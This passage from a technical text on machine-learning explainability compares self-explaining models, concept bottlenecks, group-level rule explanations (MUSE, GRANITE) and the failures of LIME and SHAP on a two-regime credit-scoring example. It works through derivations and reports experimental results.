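When the concepts are the raw features, the penalty is the distance between the gradient and the coefficients. In the case above, the gradient is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The coefficients (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) match it, so their penalty is zero. The coefficients (0, 0, 0, 0, 7, 0) have a penalty of √51, or about 7.1, so training would discourage them.

For L_h, a second network reconstructs the input from the concepts alone, producing x̂. SENN also favours concepts that are mostly inactive, so that a few are enough to describe each input. To show a user what a learned concept means, the designer displays the training examples in which it is strongest. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, one concept appeared to stand for diagonal strokes and another for stylised 2s. No part of the loss measures whether people understand the concepts.

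### The experiments of 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first checked whether SENN was as accurate as ordinary models. They used MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), COMPAS scores and several tabular datasets from the public UCI repository.

| Dataset | SENN's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no stability penalty | 99.11% | Slightly above a typical LeNet, an early image network |
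| MNIST, strongest penalty (λ = 1) | 98.7% | 99.11% without the penalty |
| COMPAS | 82.02% | 78.54% for logistic regression |
| CIFAR10 | 78.56% | On par with similar-sized networks, according to the paper |
| UCI tables | No figures | "Competitive", according to the paper |

These results show a small loss of performance on an easy task but provide little evidence about harder ones. The COMPAS comparison is with logistic regression, a linear method, not another neural network. The models also predicted the company's risk score rather than re-arrest, and the researchers had first removed cases whose score differed from that of most identical cases.

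To test faithfulness, the researchers removed features and measured how far the probability of the predicted class dropped. They then correlated these drops with the relevance scores from SENN, LIME and SHAP. They claim an advantage for SENN but show the correlations only in charts. The test also suits SENN, because setting a coefficient to zero removes exactly that term from the sum. With an ordinary image network, the result can depend on the colour used to hide the pixels.

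For stability, they searched near each case for the neighbour whose explanation differed most in proportion to the difference in input:

L̂(x) = max over nearby x′ of ‖explanation(x) − explanation(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

For LIME and SHAP, the raw input takes the place of h. A lower value means a more stable explanation. The researchers report that SENN did consistently and substantially better than every other method, but they again show the results only in charts. In one example, when they added faint noise to an image of a digit, the network's predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the explanations from methods applied after training changed considerably.

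In the comparison, LIME and SHAP used only 100 samples per explanation, against 5,000 in the timing tests of the original LIME paper, so random sampling probably caused some of the variation. But the search for LIME's worst neighbour stopped after 40 attempts, against 200 for most other methods, so it may have missed worse cases.

On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, a strong stability penalty made explanations more stable but predictions less accurate. A weaker penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it kept the network from fitting noise in the training data.

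### The two-regime example as a SENN

The two-regime example is easy to write as a SENN. Let the concepts be the six features, let g be addition, and choose the coefficients as follows:

- θ(x) = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) when X6 is at most 0;
- θ(x) = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) when X6 is above 0.

The output is then exactly right in every case, and each explanation names only the features in the formula that applies. But the coefficients break condition 3. If one case has X6 = 0 and a neighbour differs only in having X6 = 0.01, the coefficients differ by a vector of length 2 and the inputs by 0.01, so L must be at least 200. For a neighbour at 0.0001, L must be at least 20,000. No single L works for all neighbours, however small δ is.

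A stable SENN on the raw features can only approximate this function, whatever its coefficients. When the concepts are the raw features, Condition 3 makes the coefficients continuous, so the output is continuous too, but the true output jumps at X6 = 0.

One approximation moves the coefficients gradually from one set to the other as X6 goes from −0.05 to 0.05. This affects 5 per cent of cases, and L is 20. If the change is confined to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, it affects only 1 per cent of cases, but L rises to 100. At X6 = 0, the coefficients are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), the same as those of the best single linear formula for the whole model. X6 still has a coefficient of zero, although a small change in X6 within this band can change the output a great deal.

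The training penalty applies to the mismatch only at cases inside the band. A narrower band contains fewer cases, but the penalty at each one is proportionally larger, so the average penalty stays the same. The penalty therefore does not force the network to make the change gradual, even though condition 3 rules out a jump.

A designer can avoid the problem by adding a seventh concept that is 1 when X6 is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Two cases on opposite sides of 0 then differ by at least 1 in their concepts, so the jump in coefficients satisfies condition 3 with L = 2. But the designer has to know the two groups before building the model.

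### Concept bottlenecks and prototypes

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of concepts chosen by people, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis from knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrow joint spaces, and another that identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. A user can correct a concept and see the prediction change. The bird model applies the same concept weights to every photograph, whereas SENN's weights vary with the case. The designer needs training data in which people have already labelled the concepts.

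Whether accuracy fell depended on the task. The best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 17.5 per cent for a standard network. Koh and colleagues trained both halves of that model together; when they trained them separately, the error was 24.0 per cent. On the x-rays, the bottleneck model did slightly better than the standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. Supplying the correct values of two concepts reduced its error to about 0.3. Such corrections make sense only if the model's concepts match the human ones, and Margeloiu (2021) reports in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that the model's concepts may not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

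Prototype models explain a prediction by comparing the case with examples. Rudin describes a bird-identification network that learns typical parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, the network finds the parts most similar to these prototypes and predicts the species from a weighted sum of the similarities. The user sees the matching parts and the weights that the network used in this calculation. According to Rudin, such networks are about as accurate as the ones her colleagues built them from. A prototype model can also take the SENN form, with similarity to each prototype as a concept.

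### Large vision and language models

Recent work has extended these designs to much larger models, and researchers still disagree about how much accuracy they lose. *Chat-CBM (2025)* notes that concept bottleneck models often predict less accurately than black boxes. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, explains that a fixed list of concepts may leave out information that the task needs. Some designers add a second channel for the missing information, but then the listed concepts no longer account for the whole prediction.

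*Caption Bottleneck Models (2026)* uses ordinary text as the bottleneck. One model writes a caption for an image, and another classifies the image from the caption alone. On test images from the 20 classes the classifier most often got wrong, adding one suitable concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. This gain shows that the classifier responds to corrections, but the experimenters took each added concept from the correct class, so it doesn't show that a user who doesn't know the answer could supply them.

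In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) let an image classifier learn its own concepts. The score for each class is a sum of concept contributions, and the coefficients depend on the image, as in SENN. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, accuracy fell by less than 3 per cent compared with B-cos networks. Those networks are already restricted to make them easier to explain, so the comparison leaves out any accuracy lost through that restriction. In a study with 38 volunteers, people found FaCT's concepts easier to interpret than the B-cos networks' own internal features. But FaCT has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts in total, depending on the version, which is far more than the small k in the definition of a self-explaining model, though only a fraction are active in any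 one image.

*Prototype Language Models (2026)* describes a language model that predicts the next piece of text from a small mixture of learned prototypes and links each prototype to similar passages in the training data. A user can look up those passages to see what a prototype stands for, but the model does not copy text from them.

The largest concept model described here is Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built it at the company Guide Labs with a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Just before the output, a concept layer splits the score of each candidate word or word fragment into contributions from the concepts and from a remainder that has no human label. These contributions add up exactly to the score. The developers report that Steerling-8B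 comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Because this gap reflects both the concept layer and the smaller amount of training, they also trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. They found that the layer reduced performance slightly. As scale increased, this reduction did not grow, and the share of the prediction that passed through labelled concepts rose.

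## The case for explaining groups directly

A SENN can reproduce the two-regime example exactly and still leave out the most important fact about it, which is that X6 decides which formula applies to each case. Its coefficients are 1 for the two features in the formula that applies and 0 for the rest, so X6 has a coefficient of 0 in every case. Away from the boundary, these are the true slopes of the model, so no method could give better ones.

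Suppose a bank uses this model, and X6 is the length of an applicant's credit history on a scale where 0 means two years. An applicant with a short history learns that X1 and X2 produced her score, while an applicant with a long history learns that X3 and X4 produced his. Both explanations are correct, but neither mentions credit history, so neither applicant can find out that the bank uses a different formula for applicants with short histories. To discover that, someone has to compare the two cases, notice that the explanations differ and look for the feature that separates them.

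The main argument for explaining groups directly is that an explanation of one case can't describe a difference between cases, such as "the formula changes at X6 = 0". This is true even if the local explanations are all correct. In this example, an analyst could collect many local explanations and find a rule that predicts which kind each case gets, but that takes a further step, and the result is a group explanation.

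Researchers call a feature like X6 a switch feature. *Hide&Seek* (2026) defines it as one that affects the output by how it divides the cases, not by its exact value. *Learning to Explain* (2018) tested explanation methods on artificial data in which roughly the sign of the first feature determines which other features matter. A coefficient of zero for a switch feature correctly answers the narrow question of whether a small change in the feature would change the output. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several such questions and constructs data in which a feature is important in one sense and unimportant in another.

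### What a Shapley value reveals about X6

Shapley values do give X6 some credit. Before X6 is known, the expected output counts each known value of X1 to X4 at half weight, because either formula might apply. Learning that X6 is below 0 raises the weight of X1 and X2 to one and lowers the weight of X3 and X4 to zero. Each of the four features comes before X6 in half of all orderings, so the average change is

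φ₆ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄) / 4

and the signs reverse when X6 is above 0. In the first case from the example, X1 was 0.5, X2 was 0.2, X3 was −0.8, X4 was 0.4 and X6 was −0.3. The attribution for X6 is therefore 1.1 / 4, or 0.275.

The attribution of 0.275 shows that X6 mattered but not how. A model that simply added −(11/12) × X6 to the score would give X6 the same attribution in this case. The attribution also depends on features that have no effect on the output here. If X3 were 0.8 instead of −0.8, the output would still be 0.7, but the attribution for X6 would change from 0.275 to −0.125. An applicant could not tell from either figure that there are two formulas, which features each one uses, or where the border between them lies.

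Averaging over many cases does not supply the missing information. The average attribution of X6 is zero, even within each regime. Analysts often average the absolute values of the attributions instead, which gives about 0.23 for X6 and 0.25 for each of X1 to X4. A bar chart of these averages would show five bars of nearly equal height, but not that X6 determines which of the other four features the model uses.

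Permutation importance, another common measure, shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much the error grows. With squared error, the exact model gives X6 an importance of 2/3 and each of X1 to X4 an importance of 1/3. X6 ranks first, but a feature that the model only added to the score would also get 2/3. With trained models, even the ranking can be wrong. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) tests data in which a tenth feature switches between features 1 to 4 and features 5 to 8. Permutation importance ranked feature 1 first, both with a random forest and with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees.

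### Averages that describe no case

A global explanation that averages over all cases does not include what the local explanations leave out. When the coefficient of X1 is 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half, its average is 1/2, which does not match the coefficient in any case.

Averages can also hide a feature completely. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use the model

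f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4

where X2 is 1 or −1 with equal probability and X1 has an average of zero. When X2 is 1, the effect of X1 is 3x₁. When X2 is −1, it is −3x₁. The average effect is zero, so an analyst who relied on it might discard X1, although the term that contains X1 varies more than any other part of the output. Splitting the cases on X2 gives two groups with a simple and correct description of X1 in each.

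*GLEAMS* (2024), a method that fits a linear model in each of several regions and then combines them, averages the absolute values of the coefficients to prevent such cancellation. This would give X1 an importance of 3 in the model above. The average would not show that the effect goes in opposite directions for the two groups, and it would still be 1/2 in the two-regime example.

### Rules inside rules

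One way to put the missing information into an explanation is to write it as rules on two levels. The outer rule names a group, and the inner rules describe how the black box treats that group. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, call their version Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations, or MUSE. For a bank, the result might look like this:

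- If the credit history is under two years:
  - if there are three or more recent inquiries, reject;
  - if there are fewer than three recent inquiries, approve.
- If the credit history is two years or more:
  - if the applicant has missed a payment, reject;
  - if the applicant has missed no payments, approve.

MUSE's rules have no order, unlike those in Rudin's list, so a reader can use one without first checking that the earlier ones do not apply. If a case meets no rule, MUSE gives it the black box's most common label among such cases. If it meets several, MUSE uses the rule that agrees with the black box most often.

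Lakkaraju and colleagues object that a collection of LIME explanations does not show which part of the data each linear formula covers. The outer rules in MUSE specify the part each explanation covers.

MUSE chooses a set of rules R that maximises a weighted sum of five scores, λ₁f₁(R) + … + λ₅f₅(R):

1. f₁ is higher when the rules contain fewer conditions.
2. f₂ is higher when fewer features appear in both the outer and the inner rules.
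3. f₃ is higher when fewer cases meet more than one rule.
4. f₄ is the number of cases that meet at least one rule.
5. f₅ is higher when the rules disagree with the black box on fewer cases.

The user also sets three limits. In the experiments these were 20 rules, five groups and seven conditions in any outer or inner part.

MUSE starts from a list of candidate conditions, each true of at least 1 per cent of the data. It picks the best rule, then keeps deleting or exchanging rules as long as each change raises the score by a minimum amount. It repeats the search three more times on the leftover candidates and keeps the best result. Finding the optimum is computationally hard, but Lakkaraju and colleagues show that this procedure reaches at least about a fifth of the maximum score.

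That guarantee is weak. Four of the five scores are penalties subtracted from a large constant, and an explanation with no rules incurs no penalties. If the weights are equal, an empty explanation gets at least half of the maximum. The case for MUSE therefore depends on how well its rules perform in practice.

One experiment used MUSE to explain a five-layer neural network trained on about 33,000 health records to predict a diagnosis of depression. With an average of ten conditions per rule, MUSE agreed with the network on about 80 per cent of cases, while the other methods needed at least 20 conditions to do as well. Between 95 and 98 per cent of cases met some rule, and few met more than one, but an older method that also produces unordered rules did equally well on both measures. A rule with ten conditions is still not easy to read, and MUSE's rules disagreed with the network on about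 one patient in five.

A user can also choose the groups. If a doctor wants to know how the model treats smokers and people who exercise, MUSE restricts the outer rules to those two features. The second score then discourages the same features from appearing in the inner rules. Without such a request, MUSE selects the groups itself.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether it helps to search for groups and rules together, as MUSE does. For comparison, they divided the data by every combination of the chosen features' values and ran two older rule-learning methods separately on each part. Over 100 random choices of features, MUSE needed about 22 per cent fewer rules than one method and about 38 per cent fewer than the other for the same fidelity. They point out that anything nested rules express can also be written as ordinary rules, so the gain is a shorter explanation.

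The two-regime example shows how much outer rules can improve accuracy. Here the label is "positive" when the output is above 0. Without groups, a single condition on X1 predicts the label correctly in 62.5 per cent of cases. Accuracy rises to 75 per cent if the outer rules split the cases at X6 = 0 and the inner rules use one condition on X1 in the first group and one on X3 in the second. Improving on that takes many more inner rules, because conditions on single features can only approximate "X1 + X2 is above 0".

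### Splitting where explanation methods disagree

GRANITE finds groups by looking for cases where different explanation methods give the same answer. Much of the disagreement comes from how the methods treat interactions between features, and Herbinger and colleagues distinguish three treatments. A "pure" effect measures what a feature does by itself, without interactions. A "full" effect also includes the whole of every interaction that involves the feature. The Shapley value is a "partial" effect, because it divides each interaction equally among the features involved.

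In the model f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, a case with X1 = 2 and X2 = 1 has an interaction term of 6. The pure effect of X1 is then 0, the partial effect is 3 and the full effect is 6, each correct by its own definition.

For two methods with attributions φ₁ and φ₂, the disagreement in a region Ω is

R(Ω) = average over the cases in Ω of Σᵢ ℓ(φ₁(i) − φ₂(i))

The sum runs over the features, and ℓ is the absolute value or the square. GRANITE searches for a small number of regions with the lowest total disagreement. In the model above, the squared disagreement between full and pure effects is 18 over all cases, with 9 each from X1 and X2. Splitting on X2 reduces it to zero, but splitting on X3 leaves it at 18 in both halves. In the two-regime example, the disagreement is 2/3, and a split at X6 = 0 removes all of it.

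This works because of Theorem 1 of the paper. If two methods hide unknown features in the same way, the difference between their attributions for a feature is a weighted sum of only the interactions that involve that feature. The two methods therefore give the same attributions in a region without interactions. The switch has no importance inside such a region, since its effect is now in the definition of the region.

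The algorithm has five steps:

1. Take a sample of N cases, usually about 1,000.
2. For each feature, give every case the feature value of every other case and record the model's output. With ten features and 1,000 cases, this means ten million runs of the model.
3. Try up to 40 bins of values for each feature, and split the cases at the bin edge that leaves the least disagreement in the two halves.
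4. Repeat the search in each half until the tree reaches its maximum depth, a half has fewer than 40 cases, or too little disagreement is left to justify another split.
5. Work back up the tree and undo any split that did not reduce disagreement enough to justify the additional group.

Herbinger and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals in an American city from the weather, the time and the date. For each case, they plotted a curve showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies, and compared it with the average of those curves. GRANITE divided the cases by working day and by hour. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the average curve over all days matches neither. For one kind of model, a single split left 30 per cent of the original disagreement on new data, two levels of splits left 12 per cent and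 three levels left 4 per cent. A neural network and a random forest gave similar results.

These figures show that the methods came to agree, not that anybody understood the model better. Three levels of splits can also produce eight groups, each with its own explanation. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the approach suits models whose effects change abruptly. If an effect changes smoothly, no finite number of groups removes the disagreement entirely. For the product X1·X2 with both features spread evenly over [−1, 1], dividing X2 into two equal ranges leaves 25 per cent of the interaction's variance, and four ranges leave about 6 per cent. GRANITE can reduce the number of groups by keeping interactions between pairs of features and explaining each interacting pair together.

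### Different aims, different groups

The best partition depends on which disagreement the analyst wants to remove. In the model f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, Herbinger and colleagues make X4 tend to follow X3, which is 1 or −1. An explanation can hide X3 by averaging over all cases or only over cases with a similar X4. If X4 is 1, the first approach gives X4 an effect of 2. The second gives about 2.76, because X3 is then more likely to be 1 than −1. Splitting on X3 removes this difference, and splitting on X2 does nothing about it. The bicycle data show the same dependence on the aim:

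| What the analyst wants to bring into line | Features that define the groups |
|---|---|
| Curves for single cases and their average | Working day, hour |
| The same, but leaving interactions between pairs in place | Working day |
| Two rankings of features by overall importance | Working day, early or later hours |
| Averages over all cases and over similar cases | Hour, temperature |

With MUSE, the groups also depend on the user's question. If a user asks about X1 in the two-regime example, the outer rules use X1, and X6 can appear only in the inner rules. A different question can produce different groups, and both explanations can be accurate.

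Rules define all of these groups, but an analyst can also define a group by listing its members, selecting cases with similar explanations or using a protected attribute such as sex. The definition determines whether a new applicant belongs to the group.

| Definition | Example | How to place a new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Credit history under two years | Check the rule |
| Listed members | The 60 people a branch rejected in May | No method without a further rule |
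| Similar explanations | Applicants for whom recent inquiries count most | Explain her prediction first |
| Protected attribute | Women | Look up the attribute |

REASONX, a tool by State and colleagues, accepts a partly specified case and reports which outcomes are possible. In one example, a decision tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature and the warmth added by a heater sum to between 0 and 100 degrees. If the user specifies only a room temperature of −10, the answer is a very simple rule that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. A loan officer could similarly ask which outcomes are possible for everyone with eight months of credit history. The answers describe a decision tree, so if the bank uses a different model, their accuracy depends on how closely the tree matches it.

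A group defined by a list of its members suits questions about particular people, such as whether one policy change would have reversed all 60 rejections. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) mentions existing methods that look for such changes across several cases at once. Clustering produces groups of cases with similar explanations, but Herbinger and colleagues warn that the resulting regions are often hard to interpret.

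Grouping cases by a protected attribute helps answer a question about fairness, but the groups may have little to do with how the model works. Suppose X5, which the two-regime model never uses, records a protected attribute. The average coefficients are then the same in both groups, which is useful evidence that the model treats them alike. But each group still contains cases that follow two different formulas, so the group explanation is as poor as the global one. If most members of one group had X6 above 0, the averages would differ, and the analyst would need to split on X6 to see why.

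No single way of grouping cases is right for every purpose, and many groupings may serve the same purpose. Bassan and colleagues study sets of features that are enough to determine a model's predictions with a required probability, each of which divides the cases into groups that share the same values for those features. They prove that for some models, the number of sets that would no longer be enough if any one feature were removed grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features.

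### A different computational problem

For these sets of features, explaining many cases together can be easier than explaining one. The local problem is to find the smallest set that settles one prediction. If the bank fixes those features at the applicant's values and draws the others at random, the decision should stay the same with at least a required probability. The global problem is to find one set for which that probability is high when averaged over all cases.

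According to *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, the main result is due to Bassan and colleagues. They proved that, for neural networks and combinations of decision trees, a greedy algorithm, which adds the most useful feature at each step, approximately solves the global problem. For a given dataset, the set of features it finds is larger than the smallest possible set by at most a constant factor. The proof assumes that the cases come from a fixed dataset and that the features are independent. For the local problem, even with a dataset of a single case, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any such limit unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

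The difference arises because fixing a true fact about one case can make its explanation worse, even when fixing that feature improves explanations on average. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or savings. Half of all applicants have a guarantor and half have savings, independently of each other. The bank approves one applicant, who has a guarantor but no savings. With no features fixed, a random applicant has a 75 per cent chance of getting the same decision as her. If we fix only her lack of savings, the chance falls to 50 per cent. On average over all applicants, however, fixing savings raises the chance that two applicants get the same decision from 62.5 to 75 per cent.

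Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers this average, whatever the distribution of the data. An algorithm can therefore start with all the features and remove one at a time. When it can't remove any single feature, it can't remove any larger set either. For a fixed dataset, this takes a reasonable time with any model that runs quickly, even if the features are not independent. The same procedure can stop too early in the local problem, because removing two features together may work even when removing either one alone fails.

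The local and global problems also have different answers. In the two-regime example, three features, X6 and the two in the formula that applies, are enough to determine whether the output is positive in any one case. Determining this for all cases takes five. An algorithm that finds the five has not identified which three matter to a given applicant, nor would those three reveal the other formula. The theorem does not establish which answer is more useful, and it does not cover attributions such as those from LIME or SHAP.

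*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* objects that a fixed dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible cases when there are many features, and shows that greedy selection can miss features that help only in combination. In one artificial test, one feature was useful alone and the others only together. The greedy algorithm picked the feature that was useful alone and stopped in 28 of 30 runs with explanations of three or more features. The paper's own algorithm found the best set in all 40 of its runs. The difference was small on nine real datasets, where the new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy one in 211. The greedy algorithm's error there was never more than 0.018 above the best possible. On the datasets for which the paper gives times in its main comparison, the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes to choose five features, while the greedy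 one took less than a second.

The new algorithm's guarantee covers all combinations of feature values, not just those in a dataset, but it still assumes that features are independent. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, the best set of three features was whether a person is over 31, is under 25 and has more than two prior offences. These features define eight groups, two of which are impossible because they require a person to be both over 31 and under 25.

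## Whether a local explanation names the features the model uses

Suppose an applicant has X6 = −0.3, so the two-regime model scores her with X1 + X2. A faithful local explanation names those two features and leaves out X3 and X4. LIME and SHAP can both assign importance to X3 and X4, for different reasons.

### How LIME's answer depends on the neighbourhood

Someone has to choose how far LIME's neighbourhood extends. The effect of that choice is easiest to see with a least-squares fit to the raw features instead of LIME's binned ones.

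Because the features are independent, the coefficient of X1 is its covariance with the output divided by its variance. If the neighbourhood is so wide that every case counts equally, the covariance is

Cov(X1, output) = 1/2 × E[X1²] = 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

The factor of 1/2 appears because X1 affects the output in only half of the cases. Dividing by the variance of X1, which is 1/3, gives a coefficient of 1/2. The same calculation applies to X2, X3 and X4, so all four coefficients are 1/2.

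If every case in the neighbourhood has X6 at or below 0, the output is X1 + X2. The coefficients (1, 1, 0, 0) then fit exactly, so least squares finds them.

Other neighbourhoods give results between these two. If a share p of the neighbourhood lies in the first regime, and the features are still independent inside it, X1 and X2 get a coefficient of p, while X3 and X4 get 1 − p. For the applicant with X6 = −0.3, the coefficients are:

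| Values of X6 in the neighbourhood | Share p | X1 and X2 | X3 and X4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.8 to 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −1 to 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No single neighbourhood width suits every applicant. A neighbourhood that extends 0.3 in each direction works for this applicant, but an applicant with X6 = −0.01 needs one 30 times narrower. Narrow neighbourhoods also contain few samples. If LIME sampled evenly over all cases, at most 0.3⁶ of the samples, or about 7 in 10,000, would be within 0.3 of the applicant on all six features. Out of 5,000 samples, that is at most three or four, too few to determine six coefficients. A designer can sample closer to the case instead, but still has to choose a distance.

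LIME's default method for tables is close to the widest neighbourhood. With six features, its weights give p ≈ 0.52. Suppose the applicant has X1 = 0.2, X2 = 0.1, X3 = 0.9 and X4 = 0.8. Her X3 and X4 are both in the top quarter, where values average 0.75, compared with −0.25 in the other three quarters. With many samples, each therefore gets a coefficient of 0.48 × (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.48. Her X1 and X2 are both in the quarter from 0 to 0.5, where values average 0.25, compared with −0.08 elsewhere, so each gets 0.52 × (0.25 + 0.08), or about 0.17. LIME would rank X3 and X4, which had no effect on her score, above X1 and X2, which determined it.

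Checking how well the formula fits would give a user some warning. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, reports the local R², the share of the variation among the samples that the formula captures. The local R² is only 0.5 for the widest fit in the two-regime example.

### How LIME can lose an important feature

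LIME can go wrong even when the black box is itself linear. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg calculate the coefficients exactly for a black box of the form a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b. They assume that feature j follows a normal distribution with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ, and that LIME divides it into four bins. They weight each sample x by exp(−‖x − ξ‖²/(2ν²)), where ξ is the case and the bandwidth ν sets the width of the neighbourhood. They also leave out the complexity penalty. As the number of samples grows, the coefficient of feature j approaches

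β_j = −a_j θ_j / (α_j (1 − α_j))

α_j is the share of the weight that falls inside the case's bin. After weighting, feature j follows a normal distribution with mean (ν²μ_j + σ²ξ_j)/(ν² + σ²) and variance ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²). θ_j is this variance multiplied by the difference between the density at the upper edge of the bin and the density at the lower edge.

The formula has a simpler reading. β_j equals a_j multiplied by the difference between two weighted averages of feature j, one inside the case's bin and one outside it. If those averages are equal, the coefficient is zero, however large a_j is. This happens when the weighted distribution has its mean exactly at the midpoint m_j of the bin, which requires

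ν² = σ² (ξ_j − m_j) / (m_j − μ_j)

Suppose incomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The third quarter runs from 0 to about 0.67, so its midpoint is about 0.34. For an applicant with an income of 0.43, income disappears from the explanation when the bandwidth ν is about 0.52. No bandwidth removes it for an applicant whose income is between the mean and the midpoint.

Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the effect with the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ten features, eight of them unused. With ν = 1, LIME gave the two used features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the function is equally steep in both. With ν = 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ vanished but that of x₁ did not. They advise against relying much on the size of the coefficients.

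The formula also implies that the coefficient has the wrong sign below the critical bandwidth. An applicant in the upper half of her income bin is closer to the bin's upper edge, so in a narrow neighbourhood most samples outside the bin have higher incomes than hers. If income raises the score, being inside the bin then appears to lower it.

These results depend on how LIME measures distance. Garreau and von Luxburg use the distance between the actual values, whereas LIME's default for tabular data counts only how many bins match. Under the default, all samples outside the applicant's income bin have the same average income whatever the bandwidth, so changing the bandwidth can't make the coefficient of a linear model become zero. It can still change the explanation of a non-linear model.

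Amoukou and Brunel measured how much LIME's bandwidth affects its coefficients, using German credit data with 1,000 cases and 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80 per cent of the cases and ran LIME on the rest, with a bandwidth equal to the median distance between cases and then with half that. The change reversed the sign of 20 per cent of the coefficients, and a loan officer would have no obvious reason to prefer one bandwidth to the other.

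### Shapley values for the inactive features

Shapley values need no neighbourhood, but they also give credit to X3 and X4. To derive them for an applicant with X6 below 0, consider what happens to the expected output when each feature becomes known:

- If X6 is already known, revealing X1 changes the expected output by x₁, because the model certainly uses X1. Revealing X3 changes nothing.
- If X6 is still unknown, the change is x₁/2 for X1 and x₃/2 for X3, because known values count at half weight, as in the calculation for X6.

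Each situation covers half of all orderings, so the attributions are

φ₁ = (x₁ + x₁/2) / 2 = (3/4) x₁

φ₃ = (0 + x₃/2) / 2 = (1/4) x₃

X2 gets (3/4) x₂ and X4 gets (1/4) x₄ in the same way. For the applicant in the example, the values are:

| Feature | Value | Used for her score? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.15 |
| X2 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.075 |
| X3 | 0.9 | No | 0.225 |
| X4 | 0.8 | No | 0.2 |
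| X6 | −0.3 | Selects the formula | −0.35 |

The attributions add up to 0.3, her score minus the average score of 0, but both inactive features rank above both active ones. Unlike a poor fit in LIME, this mistake cannot be detected from the total.

Her case is unusual. An inactive feature outranks a given active one in one case in six, and both inactive features outrank both active ones in about one case in 54. By this calculation, active features would fill about 80 per cent of the top two places among X1 to X5, but Amoukou and Brunel measured only 41 per cent for SHAP.

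Theorem 2.1 in their paper generalises the derivation to any model that divides the cases into boxes, each defined by a range of values for every feature, and uses a linear formula in each box. The features must be independent. Under the theorem, a feature's Shapley value is a sum with one part for every box, including boxes that do not contain the case. A feature can therefore receive credit even if its coefficient is zero in the case's own box and it plays no role in defining the boxes. Amoukou and Brunel extend this conclusion to neural networks made of linear pieces, but the theorem does not directly cover these networks because their pieces are generally not boxes.

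The theorem still allows Shapley values to give no credit to features that the model never uses. X5 gets zero because revealing it never changes the expected output. When features are correlated, whether an unused feature gets zero depends on how the analyst defines the expected output. In the earlier example of missed payments and collectors' files, averaging over applicants who share the known features gives both features equal credit, while averaging over all applicants gives the collector's file none.

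### Contribution relative to an average case

A defender of Shapley values can reply that 0.225 is the right answer to a different question, because SHAP explains how a prediction differs from a reference output (*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, 2026). If the bank learns the applicant's features one at a time, starting with X3, its estimate of her score rises from 0 to 0.45, because the model uses X3 for half of all applicants. Learning X4 raises the estimate to 0.85, learning X6 brings it back to 0, and learning X1 and X2 raises it to 0.3. X3 did contribute to the estimate along the way, and the −0.35 for X6 partly reflects the loss of the increases from X3 and X4.

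Changing the reference group, which *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls the background distribution, can remove the problem. If the background contains only applicants with X6 at or below 0, the attributions become 0.2 for X1, 0.1 for X2 and zero for every other feature. But to choose that background, an analyst has to know that X6 = 0 separates two groups.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. Such conflicts are common. The paper cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The argument is reasonable when nobody has said what the explanation is for. But when an applicant wants to know whether raising X3 would help, there is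 a definite answer. It would not, though an attribution of 0.225 could easily lead her to think it would.

Other critics keep the Shapley formula but reject the expected output as its ingredient. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two yes-or-no features:

| X1 | X2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
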